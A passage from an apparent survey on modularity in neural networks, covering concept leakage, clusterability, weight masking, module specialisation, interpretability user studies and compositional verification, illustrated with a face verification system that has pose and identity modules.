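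Two other remedies failed. Giving the network a spare number for whatever the named concepts did not cover failed to keep other information out of the named concepts' scores, and the spare number did not reliably represent the missing concept. Removing correlations between the scores was not enough either, because two numbers can be uncorrelated and still be related. For example, if yaw is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 on some scale, its correlation with its square is zero, even though yaw completely determines its square.

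Rounding the scores to yes or no removes most of the room for leakage, but it treats a doubtful prediction the same as a certain one. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tries to preserve the uncertainty by running the network several times with random units switched off and rounding the scores in each run. On artificial data where the concepts had nothing to do with the answer, accuracy fell to near 50%, as it should without leakage. Where the concepts were ambiguous, this method was more accurate than rounding once, although it made no difference on handwritten digits. The extra runs take more computation, and a network that depended on leakage loses accuracy because its concepts alone were never enough for the task.

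Even concepts rounded to yes or no can leak information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about handwritten digits than one might expect. Ten such concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, enough to roughly describe a simple picture.

### How much an interface can carry

The capacity of a module's interface limits how much information can leak through it. An output with M possible values carries at most log₂ M bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a pose module gives its angles in whole degrees, with yaw and pitch between −90 and 90 and roll anywhere on the circle. It has 181 × 181 × 360, or about 11.8 million, possible outputs, so each carries less than 24 bits. An embedding of 512 numbers, stored at the usual 32 bits each, can carry up to 16,384 bits, about 700 times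 as much. Most of that capacity may hold nothing useful, but the format doesn't restrict what information it can hold.

Rounding alone is not enough, because 24 bits could still give each of 11.8 million people a different combination of angles. An accuracy requirement helps by limiting which outputs are allowed for each pose:

information beyond the true pose ≤ log₂(number of outputs allowed for that pose)

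If every angle has to be within 5 degrees of the truth, the module can choose from at most 11 whole numbers for each angle. That leaves at most 11³ = 1,331 combinations, or 10.4 bits. A tolerance of 2 degrees leaves at most 5³ = 125 combinations, or 7 bits. If the module gave angles only in steps of 10 degrees and always chose the correct step, it could pass on nothing beyond the pose. The designer can reduce leakage by making the angles coarser or by requiring greater accuracy, but coarser angles are less useful to the identity network. These limits are for a single photograph, so at 10.4 bits per frame, 30 frames of video could leak up to 311 bits.

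An identity module can't use such a narrow interface as easily, because comparing faces depends on small differences across many numbers. Removing unwanted information from a wide embedding can also remove the information people want. In *TEMPER*'s tests, the strongest setting of one method lowered the readout of gender to 50.5%, where chance is 50%, but its output retained almost no information about the original embedding. For a less drastic method, a readout gives only a lower limit on the leakage, and the size of the interface gives an upper limit. That upper limit is a few bits for three rounded angles but thousands of bits for a 512-number embedding, so an engineer who finds no leakage in the embedding still can't be confident that there is none.

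## Does separate wiring produce separate functions?

If each densely connected group of units reliably performed a separate function, an engineer could look for a pose module using only the weights, or create one by restricting the connections.

If no path of connections leads from part A of a network to output B, damaging part A can't change output B. Two unconnected branches, one leading only to a pose output and the other only to an identity output, will therefore always show a double dissociation, although the identity branch may still contain plenty of information about pose. But in most trained networks, some connections run between any two groups of units, so the question is how few there must be before each group has a separate function.

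### Finding clusters in the weights

Daniel Filan and his colleagues looked for groups in ordinary trained networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They treated each network as a graph, in which the units are points and the connections are lines between them. The strength of a line is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. In a CNN, each point is a whole filter. They scored a division into k clusters by its normalised cut:

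n-cut = Σ W(i) / vol(i)

W(i) is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster i, and vol(i) is the sum of the total connection strengths of the units in the cluster.

In the layer from the clusterability example, a connection of strength 3 joins input 1 and output 1 in one cluster, a connection of strength 2 joins input 2 and output 2 in the other, and the two connections between the clusters each have strength 1. Each unit in the first cluster has connections adding up to 4, so the cluster's vol is 8. Each unit in the second has connections adding up to 3, so its vol is 6. The connections between the clusters have a total strength of 2, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/6, or 0.58. Pairing each input with the other output is a worse division, with an n-cut of 5/7 + 5/7, or 1.43. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that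 leads outside it, which is 29% for the first division.

A large network can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so the researchers used an approximate method called spectral clustering. It gives each unit a few coordinates, chosen so that strongly connected units get similar values, and then groups units whose coordinates are close. In the example, one coordinate is enough. Input 1 and output 1 both get 3, and input 2 and output 2 both get −4.

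A network may have a low n-cut simply because it has a few very large weights, wherever they are. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again, repeating this 50 times (100 times for the networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs). The table converts their n-cuts for 12 clusters into the average share of connection strength leaving a cluster.

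| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits, ordinary training | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Fully connected, digits, dropout and pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small CNN, digits, ordinary training | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruning | 52.8% | 66.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% |

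Dropout means switching off random units during training, and pruning here means removing 90% of the weights. Each of the six ImageNet networks was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions, so the effect is real, but it is small. In most of these networks, well over half of a typical cluster's connection strength leads outside the cluster. Ordinary training made the CIFAR-10 network far less clusterable than its shuffled versions.

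Clusters can also appear when there are no obvious functions to separate. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 3,000 pictures of random noise with random labels. The networks trained without dropout memorised all the labels, and their wiring became about as clustered as after training on real digits. With 60,000 such pictures, too many to memorise, the wiring was no more clustered than expected by chance. Learning evidently produces clusters even when the network only memorises.

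Clusters in a trained network may also partly reflect its starting weights. In another experiment, the researchers sorted the hidden units into ten random groups before training, then strengthened the connections within groups and weakened those between them. After training and pruning, 48% of connection strength ran between clusters, compared with 74% with ordinary starting weights, and accuracy on digits was practically the same.

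Some evidence connects clusters to the task. The researchers put two digits side by side in a picture. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits were independent and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could usefully process each half separately at first. After pruning, the share leaving a cluster was 0.9 points below the shuffled figure in the first version and 6.0 points below it in the second. The n-cut doesn't show whether each cluster handled one half of the picture.

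### What the clusters do

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters like these matter to what a network does. They took the part of each cluster that lay in one layer and compared it with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Their tests included these three:

- They switched off the group and measured the overall loss of accuracy, which they call its importance.
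- They measured the difference between the class that lost most accuracy and the class that lost least. A group that serves one class should produce a large difference.
- They generated an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible. If one image can excite all the units, the units probably respond to related features.

The table gives the average result for clusters found from the weights of the whole network. A score of 1 means a cluster did as much as the average random group. A cluster that did twice as much scores 1.33, and one that did half as much scores 0.67.

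| Network | Importance | Difference between classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small CNN, digits | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested |

Hod and colleagues found that the typical cluster was more important than a random group in only two of the five networks. In every network, though, more clusters were highly important than chance would predict. Both findings can be true if a few clusters matter a great deal and many others hardly matter.

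The clusters did not specialize in particular classes. Removing a typical cluster from VGG-16 did more damage than removing a random group of units, but the damage was spread more evenly across classes. Responses to generated images gave somewhat more support for separate functions. Other ways of clustering, including grouping units that tend to be active together, usually gave scores above 1, with a maximum of 1.38. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters tend to perform coherent sub-tasks that do not correspond to classes. For example, a cluster that detects fur would help identify many kinds of animal.

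In his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), Filan writes that modularity must have some functional relevance to be useful for understanding a network. He concludes that clustering finds some groups that are important and coherent, but also some that are neither. Clustering is therefore best used as a first screening. It could help choose which groups in a face network to ablate first, but only the ablation would show whether one of them handles pose. Clustering would also miss functions that share all their neurons and differ only in direction, as in some of Saha's networks.

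### The same job learned twice

One can also start from a job and look for the weights that do it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this in four steps:

1. They trained a network on the whole task and froze its weights.
2. They gave every weight a switch and trained only the switches, using examples of one sub-task. A penalty encouraged training to turn off every weight the sub-task didn't need.
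3. They treated the weights that were still on as the module for that sub-task.
4. They reversed the switches, which removed exactly those weights, and tested what the rest of the network could do.

The researchers looked for specialisation and reuse. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses a module if it applies the same weights each time it performs the same function.

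In one test of specialisation, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra signal specified which one to perform. The operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, so the networks had specialised to some extent without any pressure to do so. A simple feedforward network with only its addition weights left tended to add even when the signal specified multiplication.

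The test of reuse used only addition. The network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to produce a + b and c + d through separate output units. The researchers gave the feedforward network one pair at a time, so one adder would have been enough. The table shows the network's accuracy. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Weights left in the network | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
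| Only those for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Only those for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for c + d | 92% | 21% |

This is a clear double dissociation between two parts that perform the same computation, because the network had learned addition separately for each set of inputs and outputs. A double dissociation therefore shows that two abilities depend on different parts of a network, but not that those parts perform different kinds of computation.

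Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether two operations share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Their explanation is that reusing one adder for two pairs of numbers requires sending both pairs to it in the same form, then sending each answer to the right place. An ordinary network has to do this routing with the same kind of weights it uses for calculation, and learning addition a second time seems to be easier.

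The same thing happened with handwritten digits when the researchers rearranged the pixels in a new way for each task. The network used mostly fresh weights for each task until it began to run out of them, even though relearning the first layer alone would have been enough to undo each rearrangement.

A face system that receives a live photograph and a passport photograph through separate inputs might likewise learn to handle pose twice. An engineer who repaired the pose module for live photographs would still have to repair the one for passport photographs. The designer can prevent this duplication by running the same network on both photographs, just as a CNN applies the same filter at every position. Both designs guarantee reuse, so it doesn't have to be learned.

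A module may also fail on new combinations of familiar things. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into a series of moves. The full networks learned every kind of command. The researchers then trained the switches on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. These examples contained all the rules needed to understand the missing combinations, but the remaining weights did poorly on those combinations. In one network, the switches had turned off almost half the output weights for the jump move. The network had apparently relied partly on weights for particular combinations rather than on general rules.

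An engineer might use only daylight photographs to extract a pose module from a face network. The module may have lost the weights it needs to estimate pose at night, even if the full network can do so. The engineer would have to test the module itself on night-time photographs.

CNNs that classify photographs also had separate weights for single classes. When the researchers trained the switches without one class, accuracy fell sharply on that class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. A neuron can be used for many classes while some of its connections are used for only one, so these results are consistent with Hod's finding that clusters of neurons don't specialise by class.

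### Two modules that need to share one bit

These experiments examined networks after ordinary training. Béna and Goodman instead controlled the wiring from the start and measured how it affected function. Their network had two modules, each a densely connected group of 25 recurrent units, with a limited number of connections between them. Each module received a picture of a different handwritten digit.

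The right answer depended on the digits and on whether they were both odd, both even or one of each, so each module had to recognise its own digit. In principle, the modules needed to share only one bit, indicating whether a digit was odd or even. If separate wiring readily produces separate functions, it should do so on this task.

The researchers varied the fraction p of the possible connections between the modules that were present. They measured structural modularity by Q, the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected if the connections were random. For two equal, fully connected modules, the first share is 1/(1 + p) and the second is 1/2, so

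Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

| p | Connections from one module to the other | Share inside modules | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 67% | 0.17 |
| 0.11 | about 69 | 90% | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |

They then measured functional specialisation in three ways:

- *Probing.* They trained a readout to identify the digits from each module's activity. A specialised module should reveal its own digit but little about the other one. (Knowing only whether the other digit is odd or even would allow a correct guess one time in five.)
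- *Ablation.* They trained a readout to identify a digit from both modules together, then switched off one module and measured how much accuracy fell.
- *Correlation.* They kept one digit the same, changed the other and checked how similar a module's activity stayed. A specialised module should respond consistently to its own digit, whatever the other one is.

All three measures gave similar results. Even with Q above 0.4, when more than 90% of connections lay inside the modules, specialisation was weak. It rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. A likely reason is that 69 connections can carry far more than the one bit the task requires, and nothing in training stops the modules from using the extra capacity. This may also help explain why the clusterability loss left Golechha's clusters no more specialised than parts of an ordinary network.

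Béna and Goodman then varied the resources, the data and the design of the network. Smaller modules and fewer connections between them both encouraged specialisation. The effect of module size was clearest when both modules received both digits. A large module could then recognise both digits by itself, so the modules specialised mainly when each was too small to handle two.

Specialisation also depended on the data. When the two digits were often the same, knowing one revealed a lot about the other, and the modules did not specialise. When one module received digits and the other letters, they specialised more. Face photographs can have the same problem. If a collection shows some people mostly in profile and others mostly from the front, the angle helps to identify the person, and a network may be less likely to keep pose and identity apart.

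Other details had smaller effects. Forcing the modules' output through a layer of only five units increased specialisation, perhaps because it left less for the final readout to compute. Giving each module its own output and using the stronger answer reduced specialisation. Specialisation also changed as the network ran, depending on when information arrived and how much could pass between the modules. Testing a recurrent network at only one moment could therefore make its modules look more or less specialised than they are at other times.

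The networks were tiny and the task was artificial, so the exact values of Q won't carry over to a face network. But the task was unusually easy to divide, which makes the weak specialisation at 90% separation more worrying.

Networks with explicitly designed modules have a similar difficulty. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated artificial data from known rules so they could check whether each module had learned one rule. Modular designs had advantages, but networks that had to learn which module to use did worse than networks that were given the correct choice. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of simple linear modules, also argues that building a network to combine its modules' outputs does not guarantee that the modules will specialise.

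### Wiring that did shape function

AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, is the best-known example of wiring that shaped function. It was too large for one graphics processor, so its designers split several layers into two branches and ran each branch on its own processor. In *Branch Specialization* (2021), Chelsea Voss and colleagues report that most first-layer filters in one branch detect edges regardless of colour, while most in the other detect colours. They found similar groupings in the parallel branches of InceptionV1.

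Nobody had assigned colour to one branch, so dividing the connections can be enough to sort features into groups. But detecting colour is a much simpler task than identifying a face, and both branches contribute to the same final answer. The designer also did not choose which features ended up together, and would have had to inspect the filters to find out.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, December 2025) comes closer to what a designer would want. It describes a fully connected network with four inputs and four outputs, where each output is a different nonlinear function of one input. The ideal network would therefore consist of four separate channels. With ordinary training, the network learned the task but did not develop these channels. Early layers can mix the inputs in almost any way as long as later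 layers unmix them, so mixed solutions far outnumber separate ones.

The researchers then added random noise to the activity of every hidden unit during training. The variance of the noise was proportional to |h|^α, where h is the unit's activity. With α = 0, the variance is the same at every level of activity. With α = 1, it grows in proportion to activity, roughly as it does in real neurons, whose firing often follows a Poisson distribution. With α = 2, it grows with the square of activity.

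With α = 0, the trained network remained mixed. With α = 1 or 2, its connections separated into four groups, one for each function. For a network with one hidden layer, the extra error that the noise causes is

σ² · Σ w² · |h|^α

where σ sets the strength of the noise, w is an outgoing weight and the sum covers all the outgoing weights of the hidden units. Suppose a unit has an outgoing weight of 2. When its activity is 3, it adds 4σ² to the error if α = 0, 12σ² if α = 1 and 36σ² if α = 2. When its activity is 0, it still adds 4σ² if α = 0, but nothing in the other two cases. Noise that depends on activity therefore rewards a network for keeping units quiet when they aren't needed, which encourages each unit to respond to only some of the inputs. Noise that ignores activity gives no such reward, and mixing the inputs costs nothing extra.

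Qian and colleagues could replace the noise with a penalty based on the same product of weights and activity, but both approaches have limits. Stronger noise made the connections more modular but the answers less accurate. A linear network stayed mixed even with α = 2, so the method probably depends on units that respond nonlinearly. The number of training examples it needs also grows exponentially with the number of separate parts. If each input has ten possible values, covering every combination takes 100 examples for two inputs and 10,000 for four.

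The benefits appeared mainly when the researchers trained an already modular network on a new task with the same structure. That network learned from less data and worked better outside the range of its training examples. By contrast, Csordás and colleagues found that ordinary networks struggled with new combinations.

Function can also separate before the wiring does. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks with two groups of units and a task that required remembering two independent things. Although the task was easy to divide, both groups responded to a mixture of the two things until the researchers added a penalty on mutual information, which measures how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. With the penalty, the groups developed different functions before their connections separated. The researchers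 suggest training networks to divide the functions first, then removing connections.

### Conditions for a face network

Structure and function have matched most closely when the tasks had different inputs or outputs, varied independently in the data, and needed to exchange little information. The wiring also had to be almost fully separate, or training had to discourage unnecessary activity or shared information, as Rossigneux and Haroun's competition between modules does. Keeping modules small helped when each one received the whole input.

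Identity and pose meet only some of these conditions. They have different outputs, and they are independent in a dataset like MultiPIE, where everyone is photographed from the same set of angles. But they share every pixel of the input, which was the least favourable arrangement in Béna and Goodman's experiments. Making the identity module too small to also estimate pose might help, but it could make the module worse at recognising turned faces.

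The connections between the modules are easier to control, since the designer can remove all but the three that carry the angles. But the identity module may still estimate pose itself, much as the network with two sums learned to add twice. An engineer could test this by feeding the identity module the wrong angles. If it still recognises turned faces just as well, it isn't using the pose module's angles to do so.

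## Are modular networks easier for people to understand?

Even if a face network has separate modules for pose and identity, people still have to make sense of them. Researchers often assume that dividing a network into modules makes this easier, but most of the measures they use, such as clusterability and ablation, don't test how well people understand the network.

### Studying one part at a time

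Filan distinguishes two views of a trained network. One treats its neurons, or directions in its activations, as features that people would recognise, such as edges or parts of objects. The other treats the network as a computer program with many steps. In this view, some activations describe the picture, while others only keep the calculation organised, like a counter in ordinary software. Someone who expected every neuron to represent something in the picture would never understand the activations that only organise the calculation.

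Filan argues that reading a network as a program seems to require some kind of modularity. The parts must work independently enough for a person to understand each one alone, and each must carry out a distinct routine that makes sense. Going neuron by neuron isn't practical, because the largest networks have trillions of parameters and a single neuron may connect to over 10,000 others. Without modules, a person has to consider a large fraction of the network to understand any one component.

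Modularity could reduce the number of interactions a person has to study. If any two of a network's 20 parts might interact, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs to consider. If each part passes a signal only to the next, there are 19 connections to study, along with the 20 parts themselves.

A variation on this argument concerns the interfaces between modules. A module's weights are fixed after training, so it processes the same incoming signal the same way every time. The module that sends the signal must therefore use a consistent code. Someone who works out that code can read every message between the two modules, and can change a message with some idea of what will happen. Similarly, working out an unknown programming language may take as long as decoding one program without knowing the language, but afterwards every program written in it is readable.

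In the example network, the code consists of three angles. Someone who discovers that the second number is pitch, and that positive means looking up, can interpret that number in every photograph. But a consistent code isn't always simple. Face embeddings also have a consistent code, since the network compares them in the same way every time, but nobody can interpret the 512 numbers in an embedding.

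### Software without clear boundaries

Programs can work well without modules. One function in MySQL, a widely used database program, runs in the inner loop of almost every query that reads data. It is over 1,500 lines long and refers to hundreds of variables. After some twenty years of optimisation, many of its conditions depend on several variables, and its jobs are hard to tell apart. Training may mix jobs together in a network in the same way, because it uses any existing unit that helps lower the error.

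This is a reason not to expect modules in an ordinary network, and it weakens any plan that depends on them appearing by themselves. That is why researchers add pressures such as the clusterability loss. Modules could still help a reader, though, and the difficulty of reading a 1,500-line function suggests that they would.

In an earlier online essay, *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, Filan argued for interpreting networks so that developers could check before deployment whether a system could do serious harm. He prefers methods that are simple and "mathematical", because it is easier to train a network to satisfy a precise definition. One reader replied that such a definition is indeed easier to compute and train for, but saw no particular reason why it should lead to anything a person can interpret.

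Training made the layers of Golechha's networks highly clusterable without making the clusters more specialised. Ablation shows that some of the modules Saha and colleagues found do separate jobs, but the researchers were not trying to find features that are easier to interpret. A block of many dimensions might control everything a network does with motion and still be as hard to interpret as the layer it came from.

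The same reply to Filan's essay also discusses how much human effort it takes to understand a modular network. If twice as many modules take twice as long to understand, the effort can grow in proportion to the network's size. If people also have to study the interactions between modules, the effort grows faster, since 40 modules form 780 pairs, about four times as many as 20 modules do. According to the reply, the effort will probably grow faster than the network because people may struggle to identify the modules that make sense to them, even when a network has some.

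Understanding even one image classifier was already expensive. If training it costs $50 and understanding it takes a researcher ten years at $250,000 a year, understanding it costs 50,000 times as much as training it. Later efforts should be cheaper because researchers have learned what to look for. Large networks also cost far more than $50 to train. Filan responds that nobody knows how difficult the task is, because few people have seriously tried, and that only a system's developers need to understand it at first.

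### Four kinds of evidence

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) penalises long connections in networks that learn by trial and error. It defines interpretability as the extent to which people can examine and understand a model's inner workings, and reserves "explainability" for understanding the model's behaviour from outside. The definition of interpretability is sensible, but it doesn't specify how to tell whether someone has understood a model. Researchers have used at least four kinds of evidence for such understanding.

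Golechha and colleagues measured the size of circuits, which were smaller in their clustered networks. Zhang and colleagues, and later Yin and colleagues, measured how consistently each filter responded to one part of an object or face. A computer can calculate both measures from the network and a set of pictures.

The other two kinds require people. Researchers can ask someone to predict the network's output, or see whether the person notices when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested both in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), although their models predicted apartment prices and were much simpler than a CNN. They argue that interpretability should be judged by what people can do with a model, and that the designer's intuition is a poor guide.

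An improvement on one measure may not carry over to another. In the CNN where Golechha and colleagues measured circuits, a circuit with about 1% of the connections would have 2,700. By their average figure, clustering would cut that to about 1,700, still far too many for most people to follow. Similarly, a reader who knows that a filter responds to noses can't tell from that whether the network will judge two photographs to show the same person.

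Researchers can also find a fault without understanding the network. Filan's thesis examines networks that had learned to predict the reward in a simple video game, where the player scores by reaching a coin. The networks had low error on ordinary test frames, but when the researchers edited frames by hand, they found that the predictions were wrong if the character jumped up to the coin instead of coming down to it. They also found that a linear formula could not accurately recover the distance to the coin from the activations. Their tools did not clearly show what the networks were computing instead.

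### A face verifier with a module for each part

In 2021, Dammu, Chalamala and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Robust Face Verification*, described a system with separate modules for the eyes, the nose, the mouth and the rest of the face. They built it in three stages:

1. They trained an autoencoder for each module. It received the whole face but had to redraw only its own part, so the nose autoencoder produced a nose on a blank background. They then kept the encoder and discarded the decoder.
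2. They froze the encoders and added a small comparison network to each module. It processes the codes from both photographs with the same weights. Training brought its outputs closer together for two pictures of the same person and moved them apart for different people.
3. They trained a final network to decide whether the pair matched. For each module, it receives a list of the differences between the two outputs.

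The system also reduces each module's comparison to a single distance and uses it to colour that part of the face, so similar noses get a different colour from dissimilar ones. Dammu and colleagues argue that people find this easier to read than an ordinary heatmap, which colours individual pixels, because they naturally compare whole features.

On LFW, the eyes module alone judged 80.8% of the pairs correctly, the nose module 73.2%, the mouth module 74.5%, and the module for the rest of the face 78.3%. The complete system judged 98.5% correctly. The best systems score above 99%, so the complete system makes at least 1.5 times as many mistakes as they do.

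The large gap in accuracy between the separate modules and the complete system suggests that the coloured picture leaves out much of what matters. If each module gave one yes-or-no vote and their errors were independent, even the best weighting of the votes would be right only about 88% of the time. Combining the four distances would reach about 93% if they were independent and followed bell curves. The final network probably does better because it receives a list of differences from each module, while the reader sees only one colour per part.

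The pictures do reveal faults in some examples. In one pair, two different people both wore glasses, and the eyes module treated their eyes as similar. In another, the module gave a large distance for two photographs of the same person because their eyes were closed in one. Dammu and colleagues suggest that the system could use such signs to ask someone to remove their glasses.

Errors caused by pose are harder to diagnose this way. When one photograph showed the face at a very different angle, some features were partly hidden and the system wrongly rejected the pair. The system has no pose module, so the colours show only that the features look different. A reader might conclude that the noses have different shapes when one head is just turned. Adding the yaw of each head to the display would make the real cause much easier to spot.

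The researchers also tested how well the system resists adversarial attacks, which make small, calculated changes to a picture so that a network gets it wrong. They changed one photograph in each pair and compared the system with FaceNet.

| Attack | FaceNet's accuracy | Modular system's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, strength 0.05 | Below 20% | Nearly 60% |
| DeepFool, second step | Below 10% | Above 70% |
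| A variant of the fast gradient method, strength 0.03 | Just above 30% | Above 60% |

The modules may not be the cause of these large differences. The two systems differ in many other ways, and Dammu and colleagues suggest that the narrow codes in their autoencoders may discard some of the noise. A fairer comparison would use one autoencoder for the whole face, with the same training and a code of the same total size. Resistance to attack also doesn't measure whether people understand the system. To argue that people do, the researchers rely on example pictures and on the claim that people look at features as wholes. They don't report asking anyone to use the colours to predict a decision or find a mistake.

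### Seeing how a model works

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran this kind of test in four experiments with 3,800 people. They showed each person apartments in New York and the prices that a model predicted for them. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some versions used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used eight. Some people could see the numbers in the formula, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the rounded predictions were identical for nearly all of them, so practically only the presentation of the model differed.

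Linear regression is an extreme case of a model whose parts don't interact, although it isn't a neural network. In a regression that predicts apartment prices, an extra bathroom adds the same amount to the prediction whatever the rest of the apartment is like, so a reader can study each coefficient alone. If studying parts separately helps people understand a model, it should help here.

In the first experiment, people looked at an apartment and guessed what the model would predict. They then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. With m for the model's prediction, g for the guess and u for the person's own estimate, the researchers measured

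simulation error = |m − g| and deviation = |m − u|

Say a person guesses that the model will predict $1.0 million, the model predicts $1.2 million, and the person then estimates $1.1 million. The simulation error is $200,000 and the deviation is $100,000.

People who could see the two-feature formula had the lowest simulation error, as expected, but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. This made their estimates less accurate, because on ordinary apartments people would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's price.

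The last two apartments tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. One had three bathrooms but only one bedroom. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1.05 million in total, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The other apartment was a real one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and a known selling price. People who could see the formula again made worse estimates, and people who had no model did better than those who had one.

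The mistake came from a combination of features. The values the model assigned to bathrooms and floor area weren't obviously wrong, but the model didn't account for how odd it is to have more bathrooms than bedrooms. Checking each part separately wouldn't reveal this. Similarly, the pose and identity modules in a face system might each work well alone but fail together on, say, tilted faces with glasses.

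Later experiments looked for the reason. The second used lower prices, in line with the rest of the United States, and gave much the same results. In the third, people first estimated every price without any model. The researchers then measured how far the model moved each person's estimate:

weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who moves from $0.8 million to $1.0 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. Again, the simple visible model had no meaningful advantage over the hidden complex one. But people who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartment for themselves.

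In the fourth experiment, some people saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. For them, seeing the formula made essentially no difference. This fits the researchers' explanation that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the strange apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight numbers also did worst at predicting the model's output.

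The participants were members of the public who saw each apartment briefly, so the experiments are better evidence about border officers or travellers than about developers with weeks to study a system. They are a reason to be careful with displays, because an officer who sees three angles, four coloured regions and a match score may pay less attention to the two faces. Showing the module outputs only after the officer has judged the photographs might partly prevent this.

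### Explaining a decision in stages

*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing explanations from a neural network that decides in stages with explanations from one that doesn't. Both networks control what a robot does in a conversation with several people. The staged network first chooses whether to address one person or the whole group, then whether to start something new or respond to what someone said, and finally what type of remark to make, such as a question or an acknowledgement. The flat network chooses without these intermediate steps. The stages had no significant effect on accuracy.

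The researchers fitted a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests, to each network's choices and used the path through the tree as the explanation. They then recruited 20 people online to watch clips of the robot and carry out three tasks:

- People rated explanations from each network. The staged ones averaged 3.59 on a standard satisfaction scale, compared with 3.34 for the flat ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.
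- People read an explanation with the robot's choice hidden and guessed what the robot would do. They did about equally well with either kind.
- People watched clips without an explanation and guessed again, then saw both explanations side by side and picked the one that fitted the robot's behaviour better. They chose the staged explanation 45 times out of 80 and the flat one 23 times. They accepted both 7 times and neither 5 times.

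The preference for staged explanations was statistically significant, but neither kind of explanation helped people predict the robot's behaviour better than they could with none. Nigro and colleagues point out that several remarks are often reasonable at the same moment, which makes prediction difficult. The test was also small, with two guesses per person and 40 in total for each kind of explanation, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

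The explanations also came from trees that imitate the networks, so someone could understand a tree perfectly and still be wrong about the network wherever the two disagree. The result is evidence about how people like to read a decision, but only weak evidence about whether they understand the system that made it. A preference can be a problem if it makes people more confident without making them more accurate. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the simple visible model than in the hidden complex one, although their estimates followed both equally closely.

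### Testing readers on a face network

The US National Science Foundation funded a project to build networks that develop modules as they learn. The project planned experiments with people to help develop tools for interpreting modular networks. A useful experiment on faces could compare a network that has separate pose and identity modules with an ordinary network of equal accuracy. Participants would see the same pairs of photographs for both networks and predict whether each network would accept each pair as a match.

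The experimenters could also plant faults that cause similar errors in the modular and ordinary networks, such as making the pose module overestimate the angle by 20 degrees when someone wears glasses. They would record how many readers found each fault and how long it took. A wrong angle is easier to notice when readers know the correct one, so some readers should get measured angles and others only the photographs.

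A third group should see the ordinary network cut into arbitrary blocks and displayed as tidily as the real modules, because people may prefer an explanation in parts even when the parts have little to do with how the network works.

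## Can modules be verified one at a time?

People can miss a fault in a model even when they can see every number in it, so an engineer may want assurance that doesn't depend on anyone understanding the network. If the network is built from modules, the engineer can write a contract for each module, prove or test each contract separately, and combine them into a claim about the whole system.

A module's contract is a checkable claim that if its input meets one condition, its output meets another. For faces turned by less than 30 degrees, the pose network's contract might be that its angles are within 5 degrees of the truth. The identity network's contract might be that it makes the right decision whenever the angles it receives are that accurate. If both contracts hold, the pose network's angles always meet the identity network's condition, so the whole system makes the right decision for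 every face turned by less than 30 degrees.

Software engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. In the usual notation, ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that whenever module M is part of a system that satisfies the assumption A, the system also has the property P. The simplest rule is

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two modules running together, and "true" means that no assumption is needed. In the example, M₁ is the identity network, M₂ is the pose network, A is the accuracy of the angles, and P is the right decision.

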